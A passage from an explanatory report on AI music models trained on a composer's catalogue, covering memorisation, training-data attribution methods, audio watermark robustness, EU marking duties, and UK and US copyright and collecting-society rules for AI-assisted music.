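Khaos could avoid both problems by training its own base model on music from its members. If each of the 200 or so composers on its early-access list contributed 75 minutes, it would have 250 hours, or one eightieth of MusicGen's total. The model would probably be worse than Stable Audio 3. The composers would also have to agree to help generate music in other people's styles, and either send Khaos their recordings or let it coordinate training across their computers. That would be a very different product from one that keeps a composer's music on her own machine.

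### When a model repeats its sources

A model trained on a small catalogue is more likely to copy from it, partly because training repeats each track many times. The ACE-Step estimate of four hours for 50 tracks assumes 100 passes through the whole collection. The model also has enough capacity to memorise a small catalogue. Stable Audio 3 encodes 75 minutes of music as about 12 million numbers, while even its smallest generator has 459 million weights. An add-on has far fewer weights, but still enough to store recognisable passages.

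The training objective also favours copying. The prediction with the lowest expected error for a noisy code is an average of the training passages that could lie under the noise, weighted by how likely each one is. As the noise clears, usually only one passage still fits, so a network that minimised the loss perfectly would always turn noise into something from its training set. A network trained on a million varied recordings can't get close to that and has to rely on patterns the recordings share, but one trained on 25 tracks can get much closer.

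The composer has to train the model long enough that its music doesn't sound vague and generic, but stop before it reproduces her old cues. Pinokio's guide suggests saving versions during training and comparing them, since the last is often not the best. If a model copies too closely, she can also lower the rank, train on shorter excerpts, or turn down the add-on's strength when generating. *LoRA in Stable Audio 3* recommends not training the part of the model that handles a piece's length when the collection is small. This is probably because 25 tracks may all have different lengths, so a request for 2 minutes 47 seconds could act as a request for one particular track.

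To measure copying, researchers generate many clips and search the training set for the closest match to each. Some use the prompts that accompanied the original recordings, or feed the model the opening of a track and check whether it reproduces the bars that follow. Audio fingerprinting can find nearly identical passages but may miss the same melody on a different instrument, so a fuller test also compares the notes.

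Another common approach uses a network to summarise each clip as a list of numbers, then scores how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. When Evans and colleagues cut short passages out of test recordings and had the medium model fill the gaps, its versions scored 0.875 on average against the originals. The model had the surrounding music and a text description but not the missing passages, so a high score can reflect a shared style rather than copying.

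A single composer's tracks all resemble each other to some extent, so a resemblance between the model's output and a training track doesn't prove copying. The composer could hold back a few tracks from training and measure how similar they are to the rest. If the model's output is much closer to a training track than the held-back tracks are, the model is probably copying. A small catalogue makes this easy to check, since a laptop can compare each new cue with all 75 minutes.

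A model that copies its training music does less harm when the composer owns that music, because she can't infringe her own copyright. Suno's users don't have that protection if its output repeats someone else's song. Composers also often reuse their own ideas, and a client who wants her sound may be happy with something close to an earlier cue.

A model that reproduces a composer's own music can still get her into trouble. If she has given one studio an exclusive licence for a theme and the model puts that theme in a rival's game, she may have broken her contract. The same could happen with a melody she wrote with a friend, or with a performance by a cellist who may have agreed to training but not to having her solo reappear in an advert. A client on the Listening Space who generated enough music might get recognisable pieces of the composer's catalogue for less than the price of licensing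 them.

Comparing each output with the composer's training tracks before delivery would catch many of these cases, and Khaos could build that check into its software. The check would miss any phrase that came from the base model's training data, because the composer doesn't have those recordings. Stable Audio 3's developers could search their 1.3 million recordings for a match, but a composer would have to rely on someone else having done that search.

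## Tracing an output to the tracks that shaped it

Khaos pays the writers and performers behind the tracks that shaped an output, so it has to estimate how much each track contributed, a task called attribution. A close copy of an old cue is easy to trace, but much of what a composer's model produces will resemble several of her tracks without repeating any of them. According to Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works*, attribution is meant to establish cause and effect, whereas copyright detection systems flag similarity or infringement.

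### The 87p to 90p result

Khaos reports that its method assigned 87p to 90p of every £1 to the correct source track. According to Boucher, the tests were pre-registered, meaning that the company wrote down its test plan in advance. This makes it harder to pick the most flattering measure afterwards, but doesn't make the tests difficult. Khaos put the results, including the failures, in a working paper, *Measured Influence*, but Boucher's article doesn't describe the failures or explain how the tests worked.

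The test's design matters because Khaos had to know the right answer to call one correct. The phrase "correct source track" suggests that each test output had a single known source. Khaos could have done this by having a model continue the opening of one track, or by training a model on one track and hiding that track among others. If the output stayed close to its source, a simple search for the best match would often find it.

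Ordinary requests are harder to trace. Suppose a client asks for two minutes of slow, tense strings. The harmony might come from habits found in six of the composer's cues, and the string sound from a dozen. No single track is the correct answer, so somebody has to measure how the £1 should be divided. A method that reliably identifies one source could still divide credit badly among several.

The score also depends on how many tracks the method had to choose from. Splitting every £1 evenly would put 50p on the correct track if there were two candidates, but only 4p if there were 25. An average of 88p could mean that the correct track got 88p every time, or that it got the full £1 for 88 outputs in 100 and nothing for the other 12.

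If Khaos adds a composer's style to a base model, it could run another test by switching her add-on off and generating with the base model alone. None of her tracks would have shaped the result, so a good method should leave the £1 unassigned, and a method that always shares out the full amount would fail.

### Leave-one-out retraining

The standard way to find out what a track contributed is to train the model again without it and measure what changes. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, define the influence of a track on an output as follows:

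$$I_k = f(y, M) - f(y, M_{-k})$$

- $I_k$ is the influence of track $k$ on the output, $y$.
- $M$ is the model trained on all the tracks.
- $M_{-k}$ is the model trained on every track except $k$.
- $f$ measures how readily a model produces the output. It is usually the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that exact piece of music.

Suppose an output has a log-likelihood of −1,000 under the full model and −1,040 under a model trained without track 7. Track 7 then has an influence of 40. If leaving out track 12 instead raises the log-likelihood to −995, track 12 has an influence of −5, so training on it made the output slightly less likely.

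In a model that generates notes or tokens one after another, the log-likelihood of a piece is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its parts. Deng and colleagues prove that influence therefore adds up in the same way. If a client used only the last ten seconds of a cue, Khaos could calculate the influence on those ten seconds alone. Models like Stable Audio 3, which turn noise into music, have no such simple sum. For them, $f$ could be the negative of the model's average error in removing noise from the output.

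Leave-one-out retraining is impractical for large collections. In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed about 0.9 hours to retrain their smallest model once on one data-centre GPU. At that rate, leaving out each of their 10,000 tracks in turn would have taken about a year.

The invented composer with 25 cleared tracks needs only 25 retrainings. At about two hours each on an A100, they would take about 50 hours. A home computer might need a week or more. But she would do this only once for each version of her model, because she can use the 25 retrained models to score every later output. If a performer who played on only one track withdrew consent, she would also already have a model trained without that track.

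Scoring an output would still require running the network 2,600 times if each of the 26 models, including the original, needed 100 error measurements. A basic Stable Audio 3 model needs only 50 steps to generate the music. The extra computation may be acceptable for a cue that a studio is paying for, but less so for a fan trying out dozens of ideas.

Retraining is also noisy. Two training runs on the same music can end with slightly different weights, so a small change in likelihood may have nothing to do with the missing track. To get a clearer signal, Han and colleagues removed 10% of their training data at a time. One track is 4% of a 25-track catalogue, so its effect should be much easier to detect than that of one track in 10,000. Training each version three times and averaging the results would also help, but it would triple the amount of training.

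Tracing influence in a small catalogue is difficult because composers often keep several versions of a cue, such as a full mix and one without drums. If the composer removes one version from the training data, the model can learn nearly the same things from the other. Each version then appears to have almost no influence, even if removing both would change the output completely. She should therefore remove related versions together.

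The 25 retrainings also can't measure what the base model contributed, because they all start from the same one. Comparing her full model with the untouched base model would show how much her catalogue as a whole raised the likelihood of the output. If the difference were tiny, dividing the £1 among her tracks would misrepresent where the music came from.

An experiment with images gives some reason to worry about this. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) retrained an image generator from scratch without a random 40% of its training data. Starting from the same random noise, the new model produced images very similar to the old model's. Their datasets were so large that the remaining 60% probably still covered most kinds of image. Removing ten of a composer's 25 tracks might remove all her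 battle music, so her model's outputs could change much more.

### Comparing the sound

The cheapest alternative is to find the training tracks that sound most like the output. As in the tests for copying, an encoder network turns each recording into a list of numbers. The program usually compares the lists with cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

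$a$ is the list for the output and $b$ is the list for a training track. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall sizes. The program then ranks the tracks by score.

This requires no access to the model's weights, so outsiders can use it on a company that won't cooperate. Complete Music Update (2026) reported in February that Sony's attribution technology falls back on such comparisons when an AI developer doesn't help. But similarity doesn't reliably indicate influence. According to Sony's slides for *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, an outside encoder may not reflect how the model itself represents music.

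Deng and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 passages from piano performances and another on 28,000 pieces based on pop songs. Both models generated notes rather than audio. The researchers then retrained the models without random groups of pieces and checked how well each attribution method predicted the change in likelihood. They scored the methods by rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

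On the pop model, three similarity measures scored between 0.014 and 0.068, barely better than random guesses. Two methods that use the model's weights scored 0.37 and 0.41 on the pop model, and 0.30 and 0.35 on the piano model. Human listeners rated pairs of pieces much as one of the similarity measures did, so an encoder that matched human ratings more closely probably wouldn't fix the low scores.

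The researchers also found what they call hidden influencers, pieces that sound unlike an output but have a high estimated influence on it. When they retrained the model without these pieces, it was less likely to produce the output than when they retrained it without randomly chosen pieces. For instance, a slow piano piece might affect a fast orchestral cue by helping the model learn how one chord leads to another, but a system based on similarity would give the piano piece no credit.

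The choice of encoder can also change the ranking. *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) compared three encoders. The main pattern in one encoder's rankings closely followed timbre, the character of a sound, and followed harmony fairly well. Another encoder, designed to recognise cover versions, had a much weaker connection with both. If Khaos switched from one to the other, different tracks could rank highest for the same model and output.

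Similarity might work better for a one-composer model than these results suggest. Deng and colleagues found that it matched influence for the few most influential pieces, and a model trained on 25 tracks is more likely to rely heavily on one of them. Similarity would be less reliable in less obvious cases, because a composer's tracks already sound alike. An output might score 0.90 against a cue she played alone and 0.89 against one with a hired cellist, and a gap that small is weak evidence about whether the cellist contributed.

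### Estimating influence from gradients

Methods that use the model's internals usually rely on gradients. A gradient measures how much a small increase in each weight would change some quantity, such as the model's error on a track. If the weight changes that reduce the error on a track also make the output more likely, training on that track probably contributed to the output.

The simplest method, GradDot, multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A more careful estimate is the influence function, which Deng and colleagues describe as a way to approximate retraining:

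$$I_k \approx -\,u \cdot \left(H^{-1} v_k\right)$$

- $v_k$ is the gradient of the model's error on track $k$.
- $u$ is the gradient of the output's likelihood score.
- $H$, the Hessian, is a grid of numbers describing how the slope of the total training error changes as the weights move. $H^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. Suppose a model has only two weights. The track's gradient is (−4, −1), so raising either weight reduces the error on that track. The output's gradient is (1, 2), so raising either weight also makes the output more likely. If we ignore the Hessian, the first weight contributes 4 to the influence and the second contributes 2, so the total influence is 6.

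Now suppose the Hessian has 4 for the first weight, 1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. The total error rises quickly if the first weight moves, so giving the track more emphasis wouldn't move that weight far. The first weight's contribution falls from 4 to 1, and the total influence falls from 6 to 3.

The number of entries in a Hessian is the square of the number of weights. For the smallest Stable Audio 3 generator, the Hessian would have about 200 million billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. One method, LoGra, handles each layer separately and compresses the gradients. Another, TRAK, also compresses the gradients and can average scores from several trained models.

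A composer's add-on would be easier to handle. In the Stable Audio 3 example, one grid has about 49,000 weights, so its Hessian would have 2.4 billion entries and take up roughly 10 gigabytes. A well-equipped computer could hold that without compression, one grid at a time.

The type of model could also make tracing harder. Deng and colleagues worked with models that generate music one event at a time. In a diffusion model, a track's estimated influence can change with the amount of noise left in the piece, so the method has to combine estimates from many stages. The correlations of 0.30 to 0.41 are therefore weak evidence of how well gradients would work on a Khaos diffusion model.

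### Unlearning the output

Sony's researchers have also tried making a model worse at producing a particular output, then looking for the training tracks on which it also performs worse. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* applied this method to a large text-to-music model. Complete Music Update found a fairly big gap between a Nikkei headline about the technology and what the paper demonstrated.

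Serrà and colleagues, also at Sony, published a refined version in May 2026. It works in three steps:

1. Copy the trained model.
2. Continue training the copy on the original data while pushing up its error on the output. Stop when that error reaches about 95% of an untrained model's error.
3. Compare the two models' errors on every training item. Items on which the copy has become much worse get high scores.

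The score for a training item is the average of 100 comparisons:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\frac{L_2^{(j)}-L_1^{(j)}}{|L_2^{(j)}|+|L_1^{(j)}|+\epsilon}$$

$L_1$ is the original model's error on the item, $L_2$ is the copy's error, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The comparison uses the same 100 random noise samples for both models and for every item. Otherwise a lucky sample could make one item look more influential than another.

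Dividing by the sum of the errors measures each change relative to the size of the errors. If the error on one item rises from 0.10 to 0.15, its score is about 0.20. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 is just as large but scores less than 0.05, because the model was already bad at that item.

This method beat earlier ones by a large margin on three image datasets, but the images were only 32 or 64 pixels across, and the researchers didn't test music. They also acknowledge that making a model unlearn an output doesn't prove that a training item caused that output. They rely on earlier experiments in which the two effects were correlated.

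Unlearning needs one training run for each output, while leave-one-out retraining needs one for each track, so unlearning makes most sense when there are too many tracks to retrain for each one. With a composer's small catalog, retraining can take far fewer runs. If clients generated 1,000 cues from her 25-track model, retraining would take 25 runs and unlearning would take 1,000. Khaos could use retraining to trace every output, or use it on a sample to check a faster method.

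### Tracks that score high for every output

Attribution studies have repeatedly found that a few training tracks rank near the top for almost any output, a pattern researchers call global influence. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market in which each creator's payment depends on an attribution score. In such a market, the creators of those few tracks would keep getting paid whatever clients asked for.

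Han, Liu and colleagues measured how large this effect is. They cut 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks in a public collection. They then fine-tuned four models, two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, and had each model generate 480 pieces in 12 genres. They scored every segment against every piece with six attribution methods, plus three variants of TRAK.

To separate the kinds of influence, they first put the scores for each output on a common scale by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. They then split each segment's score for an output, $s$, into three parts:

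$$s = s_{\text{global}} + s_{\text{group}} + s_{\text{specific}}$$

The global part is the segment's average score over all outputs. The group part is how far its average within a group of outputs differs from that global average. The specific part is the remainder of its score for a single output. An algorithm groups outputs that have similar patterns of scores.

Suppose tracks A, B and C have raw scores of 3, 2 and 1 for one output and 3, 1 and 2 for another in the same group. On the common scale, the scores split like this:

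| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Second output | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Group average | 1.22 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| First output, specific part | 0 | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| Second output, specific part | 0 | −0.61 | 0.61 |

Track A has the highest score for both outputs, but its score is the same for each, so it has no specific influence on either. After subtracting each track's average score across the outputs, B scores highest for the first output and C for the second.

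The group average combines global and group influence. If these were the only two outputs, all of A's 1.22 would be global. If the model had also made two outputs in another group, where A's scores averaged zero, A's average over all four would be 0.61. Half of the 1.22 would then be global, and the other half would be specific to the first group.

Han and colleagues found global and group influence with every model and method, but the amounts varied widely. The table gives the percentage of the variation in scores that each accounted for in two of the models:

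| Method | MusicGen small, global | MusicGen small, group | InspireMusic 1.5B, global | InspireMusic 1.5B, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDot | 10.6 | 21.2 | 40.3 | 11.8 |
| TracIn | 13.5 | 23.9 | 65.1 | 17.3 |
| LoGra | 5.9 | 7.3 | 13.4 | 10.1 |
| TRAK | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Random scores | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

TracIn is like GradDot but adds up scores from several points during training. On the larger InspireMusic model, less than a fifth of the variation in TracIn's scores was specific to a single output, compared with more than 90% for TRAK. High specificity alone doesn't show that a method works, because random scores, which don't favour the same track every time, are about 98% specific.

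The researchers also checked whether the three parts corresponded to real effects. For each part, they removed the top-scoring 10% of segments, retrained the model and compared the results with those from removing random segments. For both methods they tested, GradDot and TRAK, the outputs in question became less likely on average. Some tracks therefore seem to help with nearly everything, so global influence isn't just an error to subtract. Han and colleagues suggest that it fits a general payment for training better than a royalty on one output.

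Removing the averages also requires choosing how to group outputs. When the researchers grouped them by genre instead of by score patterns, between 20% and 57% of the top 50 segments for an output changed, depending on the method and model. The score-based groups didn't correspond closely to genre or simple features of the sound, and the researchers don't know what they represent. A composer might therefore find it hard to explain to a violinist why the grouping had changed her share.

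Global influence will probably appear in one-composer models too, and it may be stronger there because the tracks share a style, so most outputs will draw on the same musical features. A long track may also rank first simply because removing it takes away more music. But the percentages shouldn't carry over, because Han and colleagues used a varied collection, retrained all the weights of each generator and left diffusion models for later work. They also scored only the music they added in fine-tuning, not the recordings originally used to train MusicGen and InspireMusic.

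In the extreme case, a method ranks the tracks almost identically for every output. The ARIA study offers a simple test for this, which correlates the tracks' scores for each pair of outputs and averages the absolute values of the correlations. An average near 1 means the scores barely depend on the output.

On a model that writes piano notes, this test ranked four methods in the same order as retraining did. TRAK was the best, with a correlation of 0.318 with the retraining results, and GradDot was the worst, with 0.089. Four methods are too few to prove much, since a random ranking would match one time in 24.

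The audio results are more worrying for Khaos. The researchers applied TRAK to a model that generates sound in three stages, from broad musical content to fine detail. The average correlation between TRAK's scores for different outputs was 0.022 on the piano model but 0.991 at the audio model's middle stage, where it chose nearly the same tracks for every output. A method that works on one model can therefore fail on another. Khaos would need to test its method on the kind of model its composers train, preferably with catalogues of different sizes and styles.

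ARIA also examines whether the highest-scoring tracks resemble each other in rhythm, harmony or timbre. The tracks one method chose at the first stage were unusually similar in timbre and rhythm, but not in harmony. Such comparisons could eventually help separate a performer's contribution from a co-writer's, since the cellist provides a sound and the co-writer may have provided the chords. But a feature the chosen tracks share didn't necessarily influence the output.

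### Recording which music went in

A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by logging the reference track a user chooses when generating new music, so nobody has to guess later whether that track was involved. *Attribution-by-design* (2025) argues for this approach because "similarity does not imply causation" and estimates of influence made after generation are too uncertain to support enforceable payments.

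However, a log can't show whether the track affected the output. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) with MixAudio, a generator from the Seoul company Neutune. The user supplies a short recording instead of text to set the timbre and playing style of each new instrumental part, and can add existing parts of the piece to set the harmony.

The researchers showed that the logged inputs shaped the output by swapping one input at a time and generating the part again. When they changed the style recording, the part's similarity in timbre to the new recording rose from 0.63 to 0.89, and its similarity to the original recording fell from 0.92 to 0.64. Unrelated recordings score about 0.66, so the part kept almost no trace of the original's timbre. When they changed the accompaniment, the harmony followed the new accompaniment and the timbre stayed nearly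 the same.

The generator could still copy music from its training data that wasn't in the log. The researchers searched the training set for matches to 994 generated parts. At least one search method flagged 171 of them, and three of the researchers listened to those and confirmed 32 copies. In 31 cases, the matching recording was a duplicate of the user's own input that the same rights holder had registered, so the log already named the right owner.

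The remaining case was a real failure, because the part reproduced a recording whose owner was missing from the log. The copying happened again in all eight attempts with the same inputs, but in none of eight attempts without the accompaniment. The number of copies could be higher, since the researchers didn't listen to unflagged parts and left out bass and drums. The best search method, which Neutune developed to recognise different versions of the same piece, found 29 of the 32 copies, while a general-purpose audio encoder found one.

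Recording the input tracks works for some of the jobs Green has in mind. If a studio wants an existing cue to run 90 seconds longer, the software needs that cue as an input, so Khaos can log the main source with certainty. When a client only types a description, there is no input track to log, so Khaos has to estimate which of the composer's tracks shaped the output.

Even for the longer cue, a log entry may not be enough to trace the output. The first minute could come from a piece the composer recorded alone, while the added music repeats a phrase from a track with the cellist. The log would list only the first piece. A search through the composer's 75 minutes of music might find the phrase, and leave-one-out retraining could show whether training on the cellist's track had made the model more likely to produce it.

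## Watermarks, usage records and the rights in a finished track

An estimate of which tracks shaped an output is useful only if somebody can later match it to the right piece of music. To make this possible, Khaos puts a watermark in every output and keeps a log entry for it. Khaos has not named its watermarking method, which matters because the methods researchers have tested vary widely in what they survive. Boucher also reports the company's claim that a track remains a human-authored work if the composer finishes it. Whether that is true depends on how much of the music the composer writes.

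### How a watermark works

Echo hiding, one of the oldest methods, mixes the music with a quieter copy of itself that starts a tiny fraction of a second later. Tralie, Amery and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models*, use this formula:

$$y[n] = x[n] + \alpha\,x[n-\delta]$$

- $x[n]$ is measurement number $n$ in the original recording, and $y[n]$ is the same measurement after marking.
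- $\delta$ is the delay, counted in measurements.
- $\alpha$ is the strength of the echo.

They set the strength to 0.4 and used delays of 50 to 100 measurements, or about one to two thousandths of a second, which is too short for listeners to hear a separate echo. If the delay is 75, the current measurement is 0.50 and the one 75 places earlier was 0.20, then the marked measurement is 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.58.

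To find the echo, a detector calculates the recording's cepstrum:

$$c = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(\log\left|\mathcal{F}(y)\right|\right)$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency the recording contains, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is its inverse. In CD-quality audio, an echo with a delay of 75 samples strengthens frequencies at multiples of 588 hertz by 40% and weakens those halfway between by 40%, which in effect multiplies the music's spectrum by a regular ripple. The logarithm turns that multiplication into addition, and the inverse transform then converts the ripple into a spike at position 75. The detector checks whether the spike stands out from its neighbours.

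A program can write a message by switching between two delays, one for 0 and one for 1. If it can switch every 1,024 measurements, it can store about 43 bits a second.

Most recent watermarks use a pair of neural networks instead. One adds a faint signal that carries the message, and the other reads the message. During training, researchers compress, filter or otherwise damage the audio before the second network reads it, so the networks learn to use signals that survive.

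### What survives compression and editing

Yun, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *MusicMark*, compared five watermarks on generated songs. Their own method, MusicMark, adds the watermark while the model is generating the music, and the other four add it afterwards. AudioSeal-M is a version of AudioSeal that the researchers retrained on music. The table gives the percentage of songs from which each detector recovered the whole message:

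| Change to the audio | WavMark | AudioSeal | AudioSeal-M | SilentCipher | MusicMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 84 | 94 | 100 | 99 |
| MP3 | 91 | 0 | 96 | 78 | 91 |
| AAC | 100 | 87 | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| Reverb | 93 | 9 | 14 | 100 | 74 |
| Cutting | 100 | 1 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Time stretch | 96 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 96 |
| Speed change | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| EnCodec | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| SNAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26 |

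EnCodec and SNAC are neural codecs, which compress audio with an autoencoder like the one in Stable Audio 3. They tend to damage inaudible watermarks because they discard details that listeners won't miss.

Detecting a watermark is easier than reading it. MusicMark's detector was right about whether a song had a watermark at least 99% of the time for every change in the table. For Khaos, detection alone might be enough to show that a track came from one of its models, but not whose model it was. The percentages are rough, because each change was tried on only about 111 songs and MusicMark's training included several of the same changes.

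Changes of speed and pitch make the watermark harder to detect because they move its echoes to delays the detector doesn't check. If a composer speeds up a cue by 5%, an echo with a delay of 75 moves to about 71. *NeuMark* (2026) also found speed changes difficult for every method it tested, and *SoK* (2025), a comparison of nine watermarks, found that accuracy fell sharply for all of them when the pitch changed.

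Watermarking results for speech are a poor guide to music. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026), AudioSeal recovered every message from speech clips after heavy MP3 compression. In Yun and colleagues' tests on songs, it recovered none after MP3 compression, although the settings may have differed.

Neither team played watermarked audio through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it with a microphone. Their tests of reverb, noise and filtering each imitate only part of that process, so they can't show how often a watermark would survive the whole process.

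The false alarm rate matters as much as the watermark's survival, because a false alarm could label a composer's handmade track as AI music. Brulec and colleagues' own detector wrongly flagged 1.1% of unmarked clips, and 15.1% after they added white noise. AudioSeal flagged none in either test, but it missed 48% of the marked clips with added noise. Even a detector with no false alarms in 2,000 clips could still wrongly flag about 0.15% of unmarked tracks, or 1,500 in a library of a million.

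Khaos could reduce these mistakes by requiring the message to match its records. A 16-bit message, the length Brulec and colleagues used, has 65,536 possible values. If Khaos gave one value to each of its 200 early-access composers, a random message would match a composer's value in only about one in 330 false alarms. But the values would soon run out if every output needed its own.

### Editing the output or leaving the Khaos software

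A composer who finishes an output herself will probably make several of the changes in the table to the same track. She might cut eight bars, raise the tempo, add reverb and record a real cello part. The tests mostly apply one change at a time, so the mark is less likely to survive her edits than any single row suggests. If she transcribes the track and re-records it with live players, the mark disappears because it was in the audio, not the composition.

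A watermark that survives can be misleading. One generated string part could make software flag a score that the composer otherwise wrote herself. Some detectors, including AudioSeal's, can locate the marked passages, which would at least show that the string part lasts 20 seconds in a three-minute cue. They can't detect how much of the music in those 20 seconds is hers.

A bigger gap in Khaos's claim to mark every output is that someone could run the model in other software. If Khaos adds its watermark after generation, another program can skip that step. Yun and colleagues designed MusicMark partly to close this gap, but its generator multiplies the watermark's signal by a strength setting, which anyone who has the weights could set to zero to generate unmarked music. Khaos could prevent this by locking the model to its own software, but a composer who can't run her model anywhere else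 doesn't fully own it. The company has not said whether composers can export their models.

Hiding a signal in the training music might help, because the model would then reproduce it wherever it ran. Tralie and colleagues put the same echo in every training clip and trained three types of model on collections of drums, singing and guitar, each three to eight hours long. All three types reproduced the echo in new sounds. The echo also survived when the researchers mixed the generated instruments and then separated them.

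An output watermark identifies a piece of audio, while a watermark in the training data can show that a model was trained on particular recordings. In *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) studied this as a way to detect unauthorised training, and found that some inaudible watermarks noticeably changed what a model generated. A composer could therefore mark the tracks she releases and look for signs of the mark in what other companies' models generate.

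Hidden echoes are not ready to replace an output watermark at Khaos. The diffusion model reproduced them more weakly than the other models did and sometimes confused a delay of 75 with 76. When the researchers fine-tuned a clean diffusion model on marked recordings, which is closer to what a composer would do, it reproduced the echo only partly. They left the three-hour guitar collection out of that experiment because it was too small, and the invented composer has just 75 minutes. The 51 whole-number delays from 50 to 100 are also too few to give 200 composers one each. Longer echo patterns can carry more information, but the researchers didn't fully train the diffusion model on them, partly because early results were poorer.

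### Marking duties in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also requires providers of systems that generate audio to mark the output so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marking must be as robust and reliable as is technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. It can apply to a British company that offers its system in the EU or whose output people use there, so Khaos would need to comply from its launch if it has users in the EU.

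The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. Taking the piano out of a finished cue might qualify, but generating another 90 seconds probably wouldn't. Khaos appears to be the provider of the Listening Space, although a composer who offered her model elsewhere under her own name might take on the duty herself. Since August, people who make deepfakes with AI have also had to disclose it, though the rules are lighter for clearly artistic work. This could affect the use of a model that convincingly imitates a real singer.

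Britain has no labelling duty, according to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons culture committee asked ministers what progress they had made in setting up a labelling taskforce.

### What a usage record proves

A usage record lists which model made an output and which tracks shaped it. The identity of the model can be solid evidence if Khaos's software writes the entry when the output is generated and stores a copy of the output. The list of tracks is usually an estimate, like any attribution score. The record also depends on the composer's own account of what she trained on and whether she had permission.

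This record isn't a legal opinion that a track is safe to release, though a studio might treat it as one. The forensic musicologist Brian McBrearty makes this point in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance* (2026). Copyright protects particular musical expression, such as a distinctive melody, but not common chord progressions or genre habits. A track can therefore show a strong influence from one musician without infringing anything, and a clean attribution score doesn't rule out a copied tune. McBrearty is right to separate influence from infringement, though he has an interest in doing so because he sells clearance opinions.

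If a Khaos record attributes 90% of a cue to three tracks the composer owns, the studio knows where most of the measured influence came from. The cue could still contain a melody copied from the base model's training data.

The record may be more useful for showing what the composer did herself. If Khaos keeps the original output, she can compare it with the final score and identify the bars she wrote. PRS for Music expects members to be able to show how much they contributed where necessary, and an AI log together with her dated project files would be good evidence.

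### When AI-assisted music has copyright

In Britain, copyright normally protects a composition that is its author's own intellectual creation and reflects her creative choices. Using AI as a tool doesn't change that, provided the creative expression comes from her.

British law also has an unusual rule for music with no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work as its author, and protection lasts for 50 years from when the work was made. DLA Piper's *Public Domain Day 2026* gives the example of a jazz tune that was protected for 79 years. If its composer had produced it with a short AI prompt, protection would probably have ended in 1997.

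The government thinks the author under this rule will usually be whoever typed the prompt when the AI is a general-purpose one. On the Listening Space, that would be the client. The composer could argue that she made the more important arrangements by training the model, but no court has settled the point. Her terms with clients should therefore state who gets the rights.

It is unclear how the rule can work, because it applies only to original music and courts now define originality in terms of a human author's choices. The UK Government thinks a court would probably still find some use for the rule, but proposed in March 2026 to remove it because there was little evidence that anyone relied on it. The rule stays in force until Parliament changes the Act.

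British copyright protects a sound recording separately from the composition and regardless of human creativity, so a generated recording can have copyright even if the composition in it has none. The owner could then object to someone copying the file, but not to someone playing the same tune on a piano.

American law has no equivalent of section 9(3) and requires a human author. The US Copyright Office has registered hundreds of works that include AI material. Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and describe what the human contributed. Creative changes to the AI material and creative arrangements of it can be protected. *Songwriting 2.0* applies the Office's decision on a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, to songs. The Office accepted that the selection and arrangement of the book's images and text could be protected, even though AI had generated the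 images. A composer who builds a score from generated passages might similarly own the structure but not the passages.

### Registering a track with a collecting society

PRS for Music won't register music that AI generated without enough human input, and it won't represent works that rely on section 9(3). It accepts AI-assisted music if the composer's own contribution is original enough for copyright. As a guide, it suggests asking whether that contribution would qualify for copyright without the AI elements.

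In PRS's examples, the order of work matters. If a composer writes a melody and uses AI to add instruments, the result may qualify. If AI writes the piece and she tweaks it, PRS considers her "highly unlikely" to be its author and tells her not to register it. Khaos's claim that a finished track remains human-authored is therefore too broad, because finishing can mean anything from trimming the ending to rewriting the harmony.

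The edits in Green's pitch start from a cue she has already written, so she keeps the copyright in her original music. A version without the piano is still her composition. In a version that runs 90 seconds longer, the new passage may have no copyright unless she rewrites it.

PRS lets members declare that AI wrote the lyrics and register only the human music, or the reverse. That doesn't help with an instrumental cue that is half AI-generated, since there are no lyrics to separate from the music. A registration for a work without copyright has no effect, and PRS's penalties for false registration apply if the member knew the registration was false.

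In North America, ASCAP, BMI and the Canadian society SOCAN accept partly AI-generated music but not entirely AI-generated music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN will now accept registrations*. The MLC, which collects songwriters' royalties from American streaming and downloads, also requires meaningful human authorship.

### What a studio asks the composer to promise

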